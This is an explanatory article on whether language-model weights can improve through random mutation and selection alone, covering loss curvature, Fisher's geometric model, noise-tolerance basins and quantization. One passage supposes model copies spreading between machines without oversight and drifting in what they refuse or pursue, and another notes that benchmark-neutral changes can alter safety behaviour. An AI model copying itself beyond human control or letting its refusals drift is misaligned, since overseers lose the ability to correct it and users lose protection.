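# Can neural network weights evolve through random mutation and selection alone?

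## What it would mean for weights to evolve

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. The program passes data through layers of small processing units that loosely resemble neurons. Each connection between two units has a weight that sets how strongly the first unit's output feeds into the second. Programmers write the code that does the multiplying and adding, but not the weights. With random weights, a program that translates French would produce gibberish. A small language model (a network that continues a piece of text) has about half a billion weights, and larger ones have many billions.

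Developers nearly always find good weights by gradient descent, a procedure that calculates which way to change every weight. Genes evolved without any such calculation. Mutations arose at random, some carriers left more offspring than others, and over many generations the results included eyes and brains. Weights are also a kind of heritable information, since anyone can copy them from one machine to another. So one can ask whether weights could improve through random mutation and selection too, and what would happen to them if copies multiplied with nobody choosing among them.

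### Loss, scores and gradient descent

Training needs a number for how badly the network is doing, and that number is the loss. A language model reads text in short pieces, or tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is the sum, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(sₜ | s₍<t₎)

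Here θ stands for all the weights as one long list, sₜ is the token at position t, and s₍<t₎ is everything before it. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the loss, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. The loss is smooth, so a tiny change to one weight changes the loss by a tiny amount.

A benchmark score is cruder. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the answers, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and Countdown asks the model to reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Scores move in jumps because a small change to the weights either changes whether an answer is right or leaves the score the same. They also depend on things besides skill. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) points out that a strict GSM8K checker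 rejects a correct answer that does not follow the expected tag, so a model can gain points by correcting its format. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, adds that many benchmarks are out of date or overlap with models' training data, and that scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Selection on a score therefore favours any change that raises it, whether or not the change is an improvement.

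Gradient descent works on the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one slope for each weight, and the slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The procedure moves every weight a small step against its slope, takes a fresh batch of text, and repeats:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. What makes this practical is that the computer gets all the slopes at once, by working backwards from the loss through the layers. By the standard estimate that Gan and Isola use, running a network of P weights forwards over T tokens takes about 2PT arithmetic operations, and the backward pass takes about 4PT. So for the price of three forward runs, a developer learns which way to push each of a billion weights. Finding the same slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take a billion extra runs. A search by random changes gets a single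 number, the score, from evaluating each changed copy. That is a severe handicap, and anyone who wants to do without gradients has to make up for it somehow.

Developers apply gradient descent in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning trains the model further to do a particular task or behave in a particular way. It may use examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify.

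### What evolution needs

Biologists and philosophers have tried to state what a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection. The best-known version comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In his 1978 wording, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry, individuals differ from one another, offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble others, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds that most such lists combine variation, heredity and differences in fitness at their core. None of these conditions involves DNA, and philosophers have argued about whether the theory also covers the immune system or the spread of ideas.

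A set of copies of one model could qualify as an evolving population. Copying a file normally reproduces every weight exactly, which provides heredity but no variation, so something else has to change the weights. Fitness is whatever score determines which copies are kept, whether by people or by circumstance.

The philosopher Samir Okasha found a gap in Lewontin's list that matters in practice for evolving weights. Even if fit parents leave many offspring and offspring on average resemble their parents, the population may not change, because the parents with many offspring may be the ones whose offspring do not resemble them. This could happen with neural networks if copying a model that scores well adds so much noise that its copies score no better than those of a poor model. Someone could then select the best models for a thousand generations without improving the population. Mutation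 therefore has to be strong enough to change how models score, but weak enough that copies of good models still tend to score better than copies of poor ones.

The cycle also has to repeat. Picking the best of many altered copies once is selection, but complex adaptations come from using the best copies as the parents of the next round, so that small gains accumulate. Even a population that meets every condition may not change if selection holds it at an equilibrium. This would happen to a model whose weights already score better than any nearby weights, because selection would keep removing the worse copies that mutation produced.

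Populations also change for reasons unrelated to fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* entry illustrates this with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not. Over many rounds the mix fluctuates, and in a living population a variant can disappear or take over completely without being any better or worse than the rest. Roberta Millstein, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes selection from drift by whether heritable differences between individuals help cause their differences in reproductive success. In selection they do, while in drift they are causally irrelevant. The outcomes can look identical, and biologists spent much of the twentieth century disputing which process was behind particular cases, such as the shell colours of a land snail.

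For weights, it is useful to define drift a little more broadly, as any change that accumulates over copies without selection for it. A neutral change alters the weights but not the measured behaviour. Selection on the measured score neither favours nor removes such changes, so they can build up from copy to copy. They can still affect behaviour that isn't measured. For example, a change that is neutral on an arithmetic benchmark can alter how the model responds to a request for dangerous advice.

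### A random change, written out

The usual stand-in for mutation is Gaussian noise. Take the weights θ of the parent and compute

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. Each number comes independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The noise scale σ is the same for every weight and sets how big the changes are. With σ = 0.005, about two thirds of the weights move by less than 0.005 up or down. Nothing in the draw depends on whether the change will help, and that is the sense in which the mutation is random. A computer can regenerate all of ε from the single number, or seed, that started its random number generator, so a record of the mutation takes up almost no space.

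In a network with billions of weights, these draws all produce changes of almost the same size. With only two weights, the length of ε (the straight-line distance from parent to copy, before multiplying by σ) typically varies by about half its average from draw to draw. The squared length is the sum of the squares of d independent random numbers, where d is the number of weights. Each square averages one, so the sum averages d. High and low values largely cancel, so the sum's standard deviation is only √(2d). The length is therefore about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is.

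For a model with seven billion weights, √d is roughly 84,000, so at a noise scale of 0.005 every mutated copy lands about 418 units from its parent, give or take 0.0035. Practically all the copies lie on a thin shell around the parent, and their mutations differ in direction but hardly at all in size. A search that needs both small and large mutations therefore has to vary σ, which Gan and Isola do by drawing from a set of noise scales.

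### What "alone" leaves out

Weights evolve by mutation and selection alone if nobody computes a gradient or designs an edit. This excludes locating the weights behind some fact and rewriting them, as well as training a copy on better examples. Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, can still count as a rough counterpart of sexual recombination when it simply averages them. The evolution strategy is closer to the border. It moves the weights by the average of many random perturbations, each weighted by its score, so it goes roughly in the direction a gradient would indicate but uses only scores.

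In Gan and Isola's experiments, the score used to select copies comes from 200 training examples for each task, and people chose the tasks and the checking rules. This is breeding, much like the breeding of dogs and pigeons that Darwin compared to natural selection. Choosing the best of 5,000 copies puts only about 12 bits of information into the weights, the amount needed to pick one item from a list of 5,000. Natural selection happens without a breeder, since a wolf too slow to catch prey leaves few young. The equivalent for models would be some circumstance that made certain copies spread more than others, such as users keeping and sharing the ones they like.

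In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, a 1999 manuscript published as a book chapter in 2001, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio tested the crudest form of blind search over weights. They set all the weights of a small network at random, checked whether it classified every training sequence correctly, and started over if it did not. This is simpler than evolution, because each guess inherits nothing from the last. It did surprisingly well, given researchers' long-standing low opinion of blind search. On one version of a problem meant to show how gradient descent fails, guessing needed 6 tries on average, compared with the 1,600 that Bengio and other co-authors had reported in 1994 for several more complex methods. But that problem had only three adjustable numbers. On another task, telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, a little noise in the input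 raised the average from about 2,900 tries to 41,400.

Schmidhuber and colleagues took the successes of random guessing as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. They wrote that guessing "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm" and called it "completely infeasible" for realistic tasks. On their account, guessing works in a network with many weights only where solutions are dense in weight space, meaning that a fair share of all possible weight settings would work. Gan and Isola use this dismissal of guessing, from the 1999 manuscript, as their epigraph to dispute how widely it applies. They omit the rest of the sentence, which says that guessing often beat more complex methods. The two papers agree more than the epigraph suggests, since both hold that success depends on the density of solutions. Gan and Isola add that pretraining can make good solutions dense in the region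 around a large model's weights.

### Untrained networks, pretrained networks and unselected copies

Because of that, "can weights evolve?" has no single answer, and arguments about it go wrong when evidence from one situation serves for another.

An untrained network starts from random weights. An untrained language model produces gibberish, and so does a slightly mutated copy, leaving selection almost no difference to act on. Mutation and selection would have to build the network's abilities from nothing, as they did in biology.

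A pretrained network under deliberate selection is a much easier case. Gradient descent has already done the computationally intensive training, and random changes only have to adjust the result. If they succeed, mutation and selection alone account for the adjustment, but not for the pretrained weights. Such a success is evidence about how readily a trained model can change, but very weak evidence that random search could have produced the model.

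A pretrained model might also spread from machine to machine, picking up small random changes, without anyone testing the copies or discarding the bad ones. The copies would have heredity and perhaps variation, but without differences in fitness nothing would push their ability upwards, and they would only drift. The worry in this case is less that the copies would become more capable than that they would undergo value drift, meaning changes in what they refuse, prefer or pursue. Selection can still occur without a human selector, however. By Millstein's criterion, it is at work if some heritable difference between the copies helps to cause one of them to spread further than another.

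## How the odds of a helpful random change are calculated

Whether a random change lowers the loss depends on how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights and how sharply it curves. From the slope alone, about half of random changes would lower the loss and half would raise it. Around a trained network, curvature adds a little to the loss for nearly all changes, and this increase grows faster than the size of the change.

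### Slope and curvature

If a single weight moves by x, the loss changes by about

gx + ½hx²

where g is the slope and h is the curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes as the weight moves. This treats the loss as a parabola and ignores any finer shape. Suppose x is random with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The term gx is positive as often as negative, so it averages zero. The average of x² is σ², so the curvature term averages ½hσ². If h is positive, as it is at the bottom of a valley, this term raises the loss whichever way the weight moves.

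A network has many weights, so its curvatures fill a large table called the Hessian, H. Each entry gives how fast the slope along one weight changes when another weight moves. Adding the Gaussian noise σε to all the weights changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ σ g·ε + ½σ² εᵀHε

where g is now the whole gradient. The first term adds up many independent bell-curve numbers, each multiplied by one slope. The result is another bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ|g|, where |g| is the gradient's length. The second term averages ½σ² tr(H). The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures over all directions.

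The second term varies from draw to draw too, but when many directions contribute to the curvature, high and low values mostly cancel. Treating it as a constant, a change helps when the first term is negative enough to outweigh this average harm. The chance of that is

P(improvement) ≈ Φ(−σ tr(H) / (2|g|))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below x. For very small σ the chance is close to Φ(0), or one half. When σ equals 2|g|/tr(H), the average harm is as large as the typical effect of the slope, and 16% of changes help. At a tenth of that noise scale 46% help, at twice that scale 2.3%, and at three times 0.13%.

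The formula also implies that the odds worsen as a model improves, because the slope shrinks near an optimum while the curvature remains. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a seven-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family of language models. The model was fine-tuned using an evolution strategy with 30 mutated copies per round and a noise scale of 0.001. On small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a significant fraction of the copies beat their parent at first, but that fraction fell to zero partway through training.

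### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher asked the same question about organisms. He pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and the ideal combination of traits for its environment as another point. A mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the ideal. As Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, explain, Fisher found that the chance of this is

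1 − Φ(m√n / (2z))

where m is the size of the mutation, n the number of traits and z the distance to the ideal.

The formula for weights reduces to Fisher's when the curvature is the same in every direction. If each of n directions has curvature h, the trace is nh and the slope at distance z from the optimum is hz, so the ratio σ tr(H)/(2|g|) is σn/(2z). A Gaussian change has a length m of about σ√n, so the ratio is about m√n/(2z). *Coadapted genomes and selection on hybrids* uses a more general version of Fisher's model, in which selection acts more strongly on some traits than on others. This corresponds to a network whose loss curves more in some directions than in others.

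With equal curvature, a random change is much less likely to help when there are more dimensions. A mutation whose size is a tenth of the distance to the ideal has a 40% chance of helping an organism with 25 traits, but only a 0.6% chance with 2,500. This is because in a space with many dimensions, almost all of a random move is at right angles to the direction of the ideal, and moving that way increases the distance.

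Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds by very small mutations, since these have nearly even odds of helping. *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999) recounts how the geneticist Motoo Kimura corrected this in 1983. A mutation that helps only slightly often disappears by chance before it can spread, and a larger benefit makes survival more likely. Kimura combined the chance that a mutation helps with the chance that it survives, and found that adaptation typically uses mutations of intermediate size. Orr's own simulations followed populations all the way to a fixed optimum, and the mutations that spread included a few large ones and many small ones.

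Selection that always keeps the best copy of a network won't lose it by chance, but may fail to identify it because measurement error can hide a small improvement. On the Sudoku task, Dailey and colleagues found that more copies beat their parent at noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025 than at 0.001, but training made much less progress.

### What the best of N changes gains

The odds of improvement leave out how large the improvement is. Suppose someone makes N mutated copies and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The largest of N random numbers from the standard bell curve is about √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best copy therefore lowers the loss by about

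σ|g|√(2 ln N) − ½σ² tr(H)

More noise increases the first term in proportion to σ and the second in proportion to σ². The gain is greatest at σ = |g|√(2 ln N)/tr(H), where it comes to

|g|² ln N / tr(H)

For N = 5,000, the best noise scale for selecting a single winner is about twice the one at which 16% of changes help, so only about 2% of the copies improve on the parent.

A gradient step of size η lowers the loss by about η|g|² − ½η² gᵀHg. The curvature along the gradient cannot exceed the largest curvature in any direction, λ_max, so a step of well-chosen size gains at least |g|²/(2λ_max). Dividing one gain by the other shows that the best of N random changes achieves at most

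2 ln N / r, with r = tr(H)/λ_max

of what the gradient step achieves. The number r is the effective rank, which is roughly how many directions matter. If 100 directions have equal curvature and all the others are flat, r is 100.

For N = 5,000, 2 ln N is about 17, so the best of 5,000 random changes achieves at most 1.7% of the gain from a gradient step if the effective rank is 1,000, and at most 17% if it is 100. These figures are slightly high because √(2 ln N) gives 4.1, while the largest of 5,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve averages about 3.7. Correcting for this lowers both percentages by about a fifth. The random search also needs 5,000 forward runs over the data, while computing the gradient takes the equivalent of about three. Adding copies helps little, since the best of 5,000 gains only about three times as much as the best of 30.

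The share can be lower still if the gradient points along gently curved directions, because a gradient step can then go further before curvature stops the loss from falling. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, where training was confined to a small random slice of the weight space. Two problems with the same curvatures and equally distant solutions could need slices of different sizes, depending on which directions led to the solution.

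Keeping only the best copy also discards information from the other copies about the slope. The evolution strategy uses a weighted average of the mutations, in which their movements along the gradient add up and their sideways movements largely cancel. In Dailey and colleagues' model, this divides the harm from curvature by N. With exact scores and the best step size, the gain is then about N|g|²/(2 tr(H)) as long as N is well below the effective rank. This gain grows in proportion to N rather than its logarithm, and for 30 copies it is more than four times the formula's value for the best of 30. Dailey and colleagues also tried applying only the best of 30 mutations, shrunk to the length of an ordinary update. This improved the model even though the full-size mutation often made it worse, but averaging improved it significantly more.

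### Why the number of weights drops out

None of these gains depends directly on the number of weights. A mutation with a noise scale of 0.005 moves a seven-billion-weight model 418 units, but typically only about 0.005 units of that movement are along the gradient. The rest is perpendicular to the gradient and does harm only where the loss curves. Adding weights that don't affect the loss increases the perpendicular movement without changing |g| or tr(H).

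In Fisher's model every direction curves equally, so the effective rank equals the number of traits, n, and cannot stay low as n grows. Nichol and colleagues report that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, a result Orr called the "cost of complexity." The slowdown is smaller if each mutation affects only some of the traits.

A network avoids this disadvantage only if most of its directions are very flat. One illustration in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial loss with 128 directions, 16 with a curvature of 1 and 112 with a curvature of 0.05, which gives an effective rank of 21.6. If a billion directions of curvature 0.05 replaced the 112, the effective rank would be about 50 million, and picking the best of any practical number of copies would gain almost nothing. Whether size matters therefore depends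 on how curvature is distributed across the weights of real networks.

Liang and colleagues hypothesise that the number of strongly curved directions does not grow in proportion to the number of weights. They tested four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights on GSM8K, on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and on WinoGrande, which asks which of two options completes a sentence. For each model, task and noise scale, they made 240 mutated copies and scored them on the same 320 questions. At a noise scale of 0.0003, the gain from picking the best of N copies levelled off at an N of around 30 to 40 for every size of model. If improvement lay in one rare direction, bigger models would have needed more copies to find it. Each task also had a range of noise scales at which the best of 30 copies beat the parent at all four model sizes.

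The levelling off is weak evidence for their hypothesis, because the best of 30 draws from any bell curve centred on zero is already, on average, 91% as high as the best of 50, the largest number Liang and colleagues tried. They also attribute the levelling off to this general property of maxima. The gains did not disappear as the models became 14 times larger, which does support their hypothesis. They did not measure the full Hessian, but a rough estimate from 100 GSM8K questions showed its effective rank falling as models grew. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also found that most of the movement in an evolution strategy's updates has little effect on the task.

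*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues instead that direct search over all the weights becomes "ineffective and unstable" in large language models because the number of copies cannot grow in step with the number of weights. It proposes searching only a small set of directions relevant to the task. The claim that direct search is ineffective is hard to reconcile with Dailey and colleagues' runs, in which 30 copies per round steadily improved a seven-billion-weight model. The claim that it is unstable has more support, since Liang and colleagues saw the training score rise and then fall in longer runs. They attribute this to fast early gains along the sharply curved directions, followed by a slow buildup of noise along the many gently curved ones.

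### Where the approximation fails

The formulas assume that the loss is close to a parabola over the length of a mutation, that its total curvature is positive, that many directions contribute to the curvature, and that selection uses the exact loss. The assumption about many directions is fairly safe, because with an effective rank of 100 the curvature term varies by at most 14% of its average. The other three are less safe, as Liang and colleagues' measurements show. The table gives the share of the 240 mutated copies that scored higher than their parent on GSM8K.

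| Weights in the model | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.0003 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 86.7% | 63.3% | 44.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 29.6% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 65.4% | 43.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |

For the largest model, the formula matches the general shape of the results. It has one unknown, tr(H)/(2|g|), and setting it to match the table's 10.8% at σ = 0.001 gives predictions of 45% at 0.0001, 36% at 0.0003 and 0.01% at 0.003. But when total curvature is positive, the formula can't exceed 50%, and the table includes values of 65.4% and 86.7%. The formula also can't explain why so few tiny changes helped the smallest model.

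The likely cause is that scores, unlike the loss, change in steps. Dailey and colleagues measured the Sudoku score along a straight line through the weights and found that it rose and fell over distances much shorter than a typical mutation. A parent in one of the dips will score lower than most of its slightly altered copies, while a parent on a peak will score higher than nearly all of them. The improvements behind the 65.4% were small, averaging about one more correct answer out of 320 questions.

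Steps can also be too small for selection to favor any copy. When Liang and colleagues added noise of 0.0001 to the smallest model, none of the 240 copies did better on WinoGrande, and the average change was zero. The formula predicts that nearly half should have improved. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a minimum number of copies, below which almost no comparison between them gives a usable signal. The coarseness of the score determines this minimum.

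The parabola fails for large mutations because the harm cannot keep growing with σ². On GSM8K, the seven-billion-weight model lost on average about 1 percentage point of accuracy at a noise scale of 0.001, 6 points at 0.003 and 93 points at 0.01. Scaling up the first loss in proportion to σ² would give 9 points at 0.003 and 104 at 0.01, but the model had only 94 points to lose. Researchers therefore cannot determine how much noise a network survives from the slope and curvature at the original weights, and have to add the noise and test the result.

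## How much random change a trained network tolerates

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, ran this test on language models with seven or eight billion weights. Benchmark scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain scale, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the tolerated region a basin because they plot the loss of score, so good performance appears as a flat floor. Further evidence comes from quantization, the routine practice of storing weights with fewer bits, which shifts nearly every weight slightly.

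### The floor and the edge

Chen and colleagues drew a random number from a bell curve for every weight in a model. Together these numbers set a random direction δ, and the researchers then tested the model at θ + αδ for a series of values of α. This is the mutation formula with α as the noise scale, except that the direction stays the same as the noise grows. They tested chat versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-weight model from Mistral on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse).

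For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers stayed at 0.76 on MMLU and 0.84 on GSM8K up to a noise scale of 0.0015. On AdvBench every response was safe up to 0.001. HumanEval had a softer edge:

| Noise scale | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of HumanEval tasks solved | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues write that scores inside the basin "remain literally unchanged", which is true to two decimal places. Rounding to that precision can hide changes to several answers in every thousand. In Liang and colleagues' tests, even noise of 0.0001 changed individual answers, so the basin floor is not completely flat.

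The published curves show one random direction per model because other directions gave nearly identical results. To check how general this is, Chen and colleagues drew many directions and counted how many left Qwen2.5-7B's AdvBench score exactly unchanged. From this count, they calculated a lower limit on the share of all possible directions that do so, using a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions leave the score unchanged at a stated noise scale of 0.01, and more than 65% do at 0.02.

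The shares are believable, but the noise scales are probably ten times too high. Elsewhere in the paper, the AdvBench score stays constant only up to a noise scale of 0.001, and programming ability is gone by 0.006. The paper also gives the basin size used in its theoretical part as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Liang and colleagues' seven-billion-weight model lost 93 points on GSM8K at 0.01.

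Larger models have wider basins. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest model, with half a billion weights, had no flat floor, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the seven-billion-weight model's. If the loss is roughly a parabola, a model that tolerates twice the noise scale has a quarter of the total curvature, and here that model has more than four times as many weights. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite extreme, in which tiny two-layer networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks lost accuracy rapidly as noise increased.

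The way a network is trained also affects how much random change it tolerates. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a language model with 127 million weights, adding fresh noise to the weights of one version at every training step. Tested without noise, the two had almost the same loss, 3.05 for the ordinary version and 3.11 for the noise-trained one. At a noise scale of 0.035, the ordinary version's loss rose to 7.41, while the noise-trained version's rose only to 3.52.

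### Why scores hold while probabilities shift

An earlier study by Peng and colleagues found that performance declines gradually as noise increases, with no range over which it stays constant. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how performance was measured. Peng and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to given text, and when Chen and colleagues used that measure on Qwen2.5-7B, their curve became smooth too.

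Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1. If noise lowers the 0.8 to 0.6, the loss on that token rises from 0.22 to 0.51. But a model that always picks the most likely token would still pick the same one. Its answer would change only if the runner-up became more likely than the correct token.

The score may collapse suddenly, even if small errors increase steadily, because the answers are long. A worked solution to an arithmetic problem can run to 200 tokens, and one bad token can spoil it. If noise causes a fatal error in one token out of 10,000, about 2% of solutions fail. At one in 1,000, 18% fail, and at one in 100, 87% fail. This calculation ignores the possibility that a model corrects its mistakes.

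Noise inside the basin can also change the text without changing the score. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies of it for a plan to hack a government database, with random token sampling turned off. The copies all refused, but they worded their answers differently, and one added an offer to explain cybersecurity instead.

### Why the worst direction is a cliff

A network's tolerance for random mutations is a poor predictor of its tolerance for the most damaging change of the same size. Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the direction that damages a model most, and scaled it to the same length as a random mutation. Every model they tested lost all its measured abilities at the smallest step they plotted.

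This is compatible with a wide basin. At a noise scale of 0.001, a random mutation of a seven-billion-weight model has a length of 84 units but moves only about 0.001 units along any particular direction. The worst-case change has the same length but lies entirely along one direction to which the loss is very sensitive. In the parabola approximation, the random mutation adds ½σ² tr(H) to the loss, while a change of the same length along the most sharply curved direction adds ½σ²dλ_max, where d is the number of weights. The worst-case increase is d/r times larger, where r is the effective rank. With an effective rank of 1,000, that is seven million times. The approximation breaks down long before the loss gets that high, but the ratio is large enough to explain the cliff. Random mutation never reaches the cliff by accident because moving even one unit along a given direction would take a draw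 a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

Training moves weights in directions that are far from random, so it achieves more over a short distance than random change does. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of only 26 units between the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and the raw pretrained model, which they found unable to hold a conversation. A random move three times as long had no effect they could measure. The mathematics version of the same model works even though it is 1,821 units away, far outside a basin that they put at 251 units. Good weights therefore exist well beyond the basin, but a random walk is very unlikely to find them.

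Chen and colleagues also prove that a basin gives some protection against the worst direction. If noisy copies of a model average a score of p, then after the model moves a distance D in any direction whatever, its noisy copies still average at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, this guarantee has fallen to 50% by a distance of 0.004 units. The same model tolerates random moves of 251 units, so the guarantee covers only a minute part of the basin.

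### Rounding as a natural experiment

Developers usually keep weights in 16 bits each. Quantizing them to b bits leaves 2ᵇ possible values. In the simplest method, which Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, describe, the software takes a small group of weights, finds the largest and smallest, and spaces the allowed values evenly between them. The gap between neighbouring values is

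s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

and every weight moves to the nearest allowed value. No weight moves by more than s/2, and the typical change is about s/√12.

For example, a group of weights might range from −0.06 to 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly the size of weights in models like these.

| Bits | Allowed values | Gap | Typical change | Squared error relative to squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
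| 8 | 256 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.008 | 0.0023 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 33% |

Rounding weights to 8 bits changes them very little, and *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) treats this precision as nearly lossless. At 4 bits, a typical weight changes by more than a tenth of its size. Malinovskii and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with a refined rounding method that uses no data. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) rose from 5.61 to 6.02 at about 4 bits and to 7.11 at 3.25 bits. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.4% to 63.3% and then 57.6%.

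Their linearity theorem relates the two kinds of error. For each layer l, let t² be the squared length of the change to its weights, divided by the squared length of the weights themselves. For small changes, the average perplexity afterwards is

PPL(changed) ≈ PPL(original) + Σₗ αₗtₗ²

where αₗ is a constant for each layer. The squares appear because only curvature matters at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Double the error in every layer and the added perplexity quadruples.

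Malinovskii and colleagues found the constants by adding Gaussian noise to one layer at a time, at 15 noise scales, and recording the perplexity. They then used the constants to predict how much damage rounding would do to Llama-3.1-8B. The predictions were close from 8 bits down to about 3, but failed below that. Within that range, the damage depends on the size of the error in each layer, and it makes little difference whether rounding or random noise produced the error. Every model run at 4 bits is therefore some evidence about how a mutated model would behave.

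The theorem assumes that curvature is similar for all weights within a layer. Malinovskii and colleagues checked this assumption only on small samples of weights from a 125-million-parameter model.

### Why fitted rounding does better

GPTQ, a widely used method, improves on blind rounding by running sample text through the model and choosing rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible. Suppose two weights are both 0.007, their inputs are nearly always equal, and the nearest allowed values are 0.004 and 0.012. Rounding both to the nearest value, 0.004, gives a total of 0.008 instead of 0.014. Rounding one down and the other up gives 0.016, which is much closer, even though the second weight moves further than it had to. Fitting the rounding to sample text produces many such cancellations, while rounding up or down at random produces them only by chance. Random rounding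 also has, on average, twice the squared error of rounding to the nearest value.

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that the error in the weights matches the error in a layer's output only if the inputs are equally strong in every direction. Real inputs are stronger in some directions than others, so fitted rounding can put its errors where the inputs are weak. Blind methods lack this advantage but can partly make up for it by keeping the errors small. Malinovskii and colleagues spaced the allowed values better and gave sensitive layers more bits, reaching a perplexity of 5.91 on Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits without data, compared with 6.24 for GPTQ at almost the same size.

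Fitting matters most at the lowest precisions. In Malinovskii and colleagues' 2024 comparison on the older Llama-2-7B, the best fitted method raised perplexity from 5.12 to 5.17 at about 4 bits, 5.38 at 3 and 6.82 at 2. The 2-bit result depends on choosing errors that do little harm, so we shouldn't expect random changes of the same size to be as mild. Models trained from the start with weights that take only two or three values aren't evidence of tolerance to random change either, because gradient descent fitted those weights with the rounding already in place.

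### What heavily trained models lose

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how the damage from rounding depends on training. They trained 465 small language models, quantized them, and found that the increase in loss follows

δ = C (D^a / N^b) e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits, and the other letters are fitted constants. Damage grows with training data, shrinks with model size and rises exponentially as bits are removed. The linearity theorem would lead one to expect the exponential, because each lost bit roughly quadruples the squared error. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that damage to the Pythia models, a family released with snapshots from throughout training, grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.53. Ten times the data then means 3.4 times the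 damage.

By Malinovskii and colleagues' figures, GPTQ at about 4 bits raised the perplexity of two full-sized models, Llama-2-7B by 3% and Llama-3.1-8B by 11%. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, but the comparison is rough because much else differs between the two.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with Gaussian noise in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added noise of a fixed size. The noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more tokens. Past a certain point, this added sensitivity outweighed the benefit of longer training, so the longer-trained models did worse than shorter-trained ones after noise was added to both.

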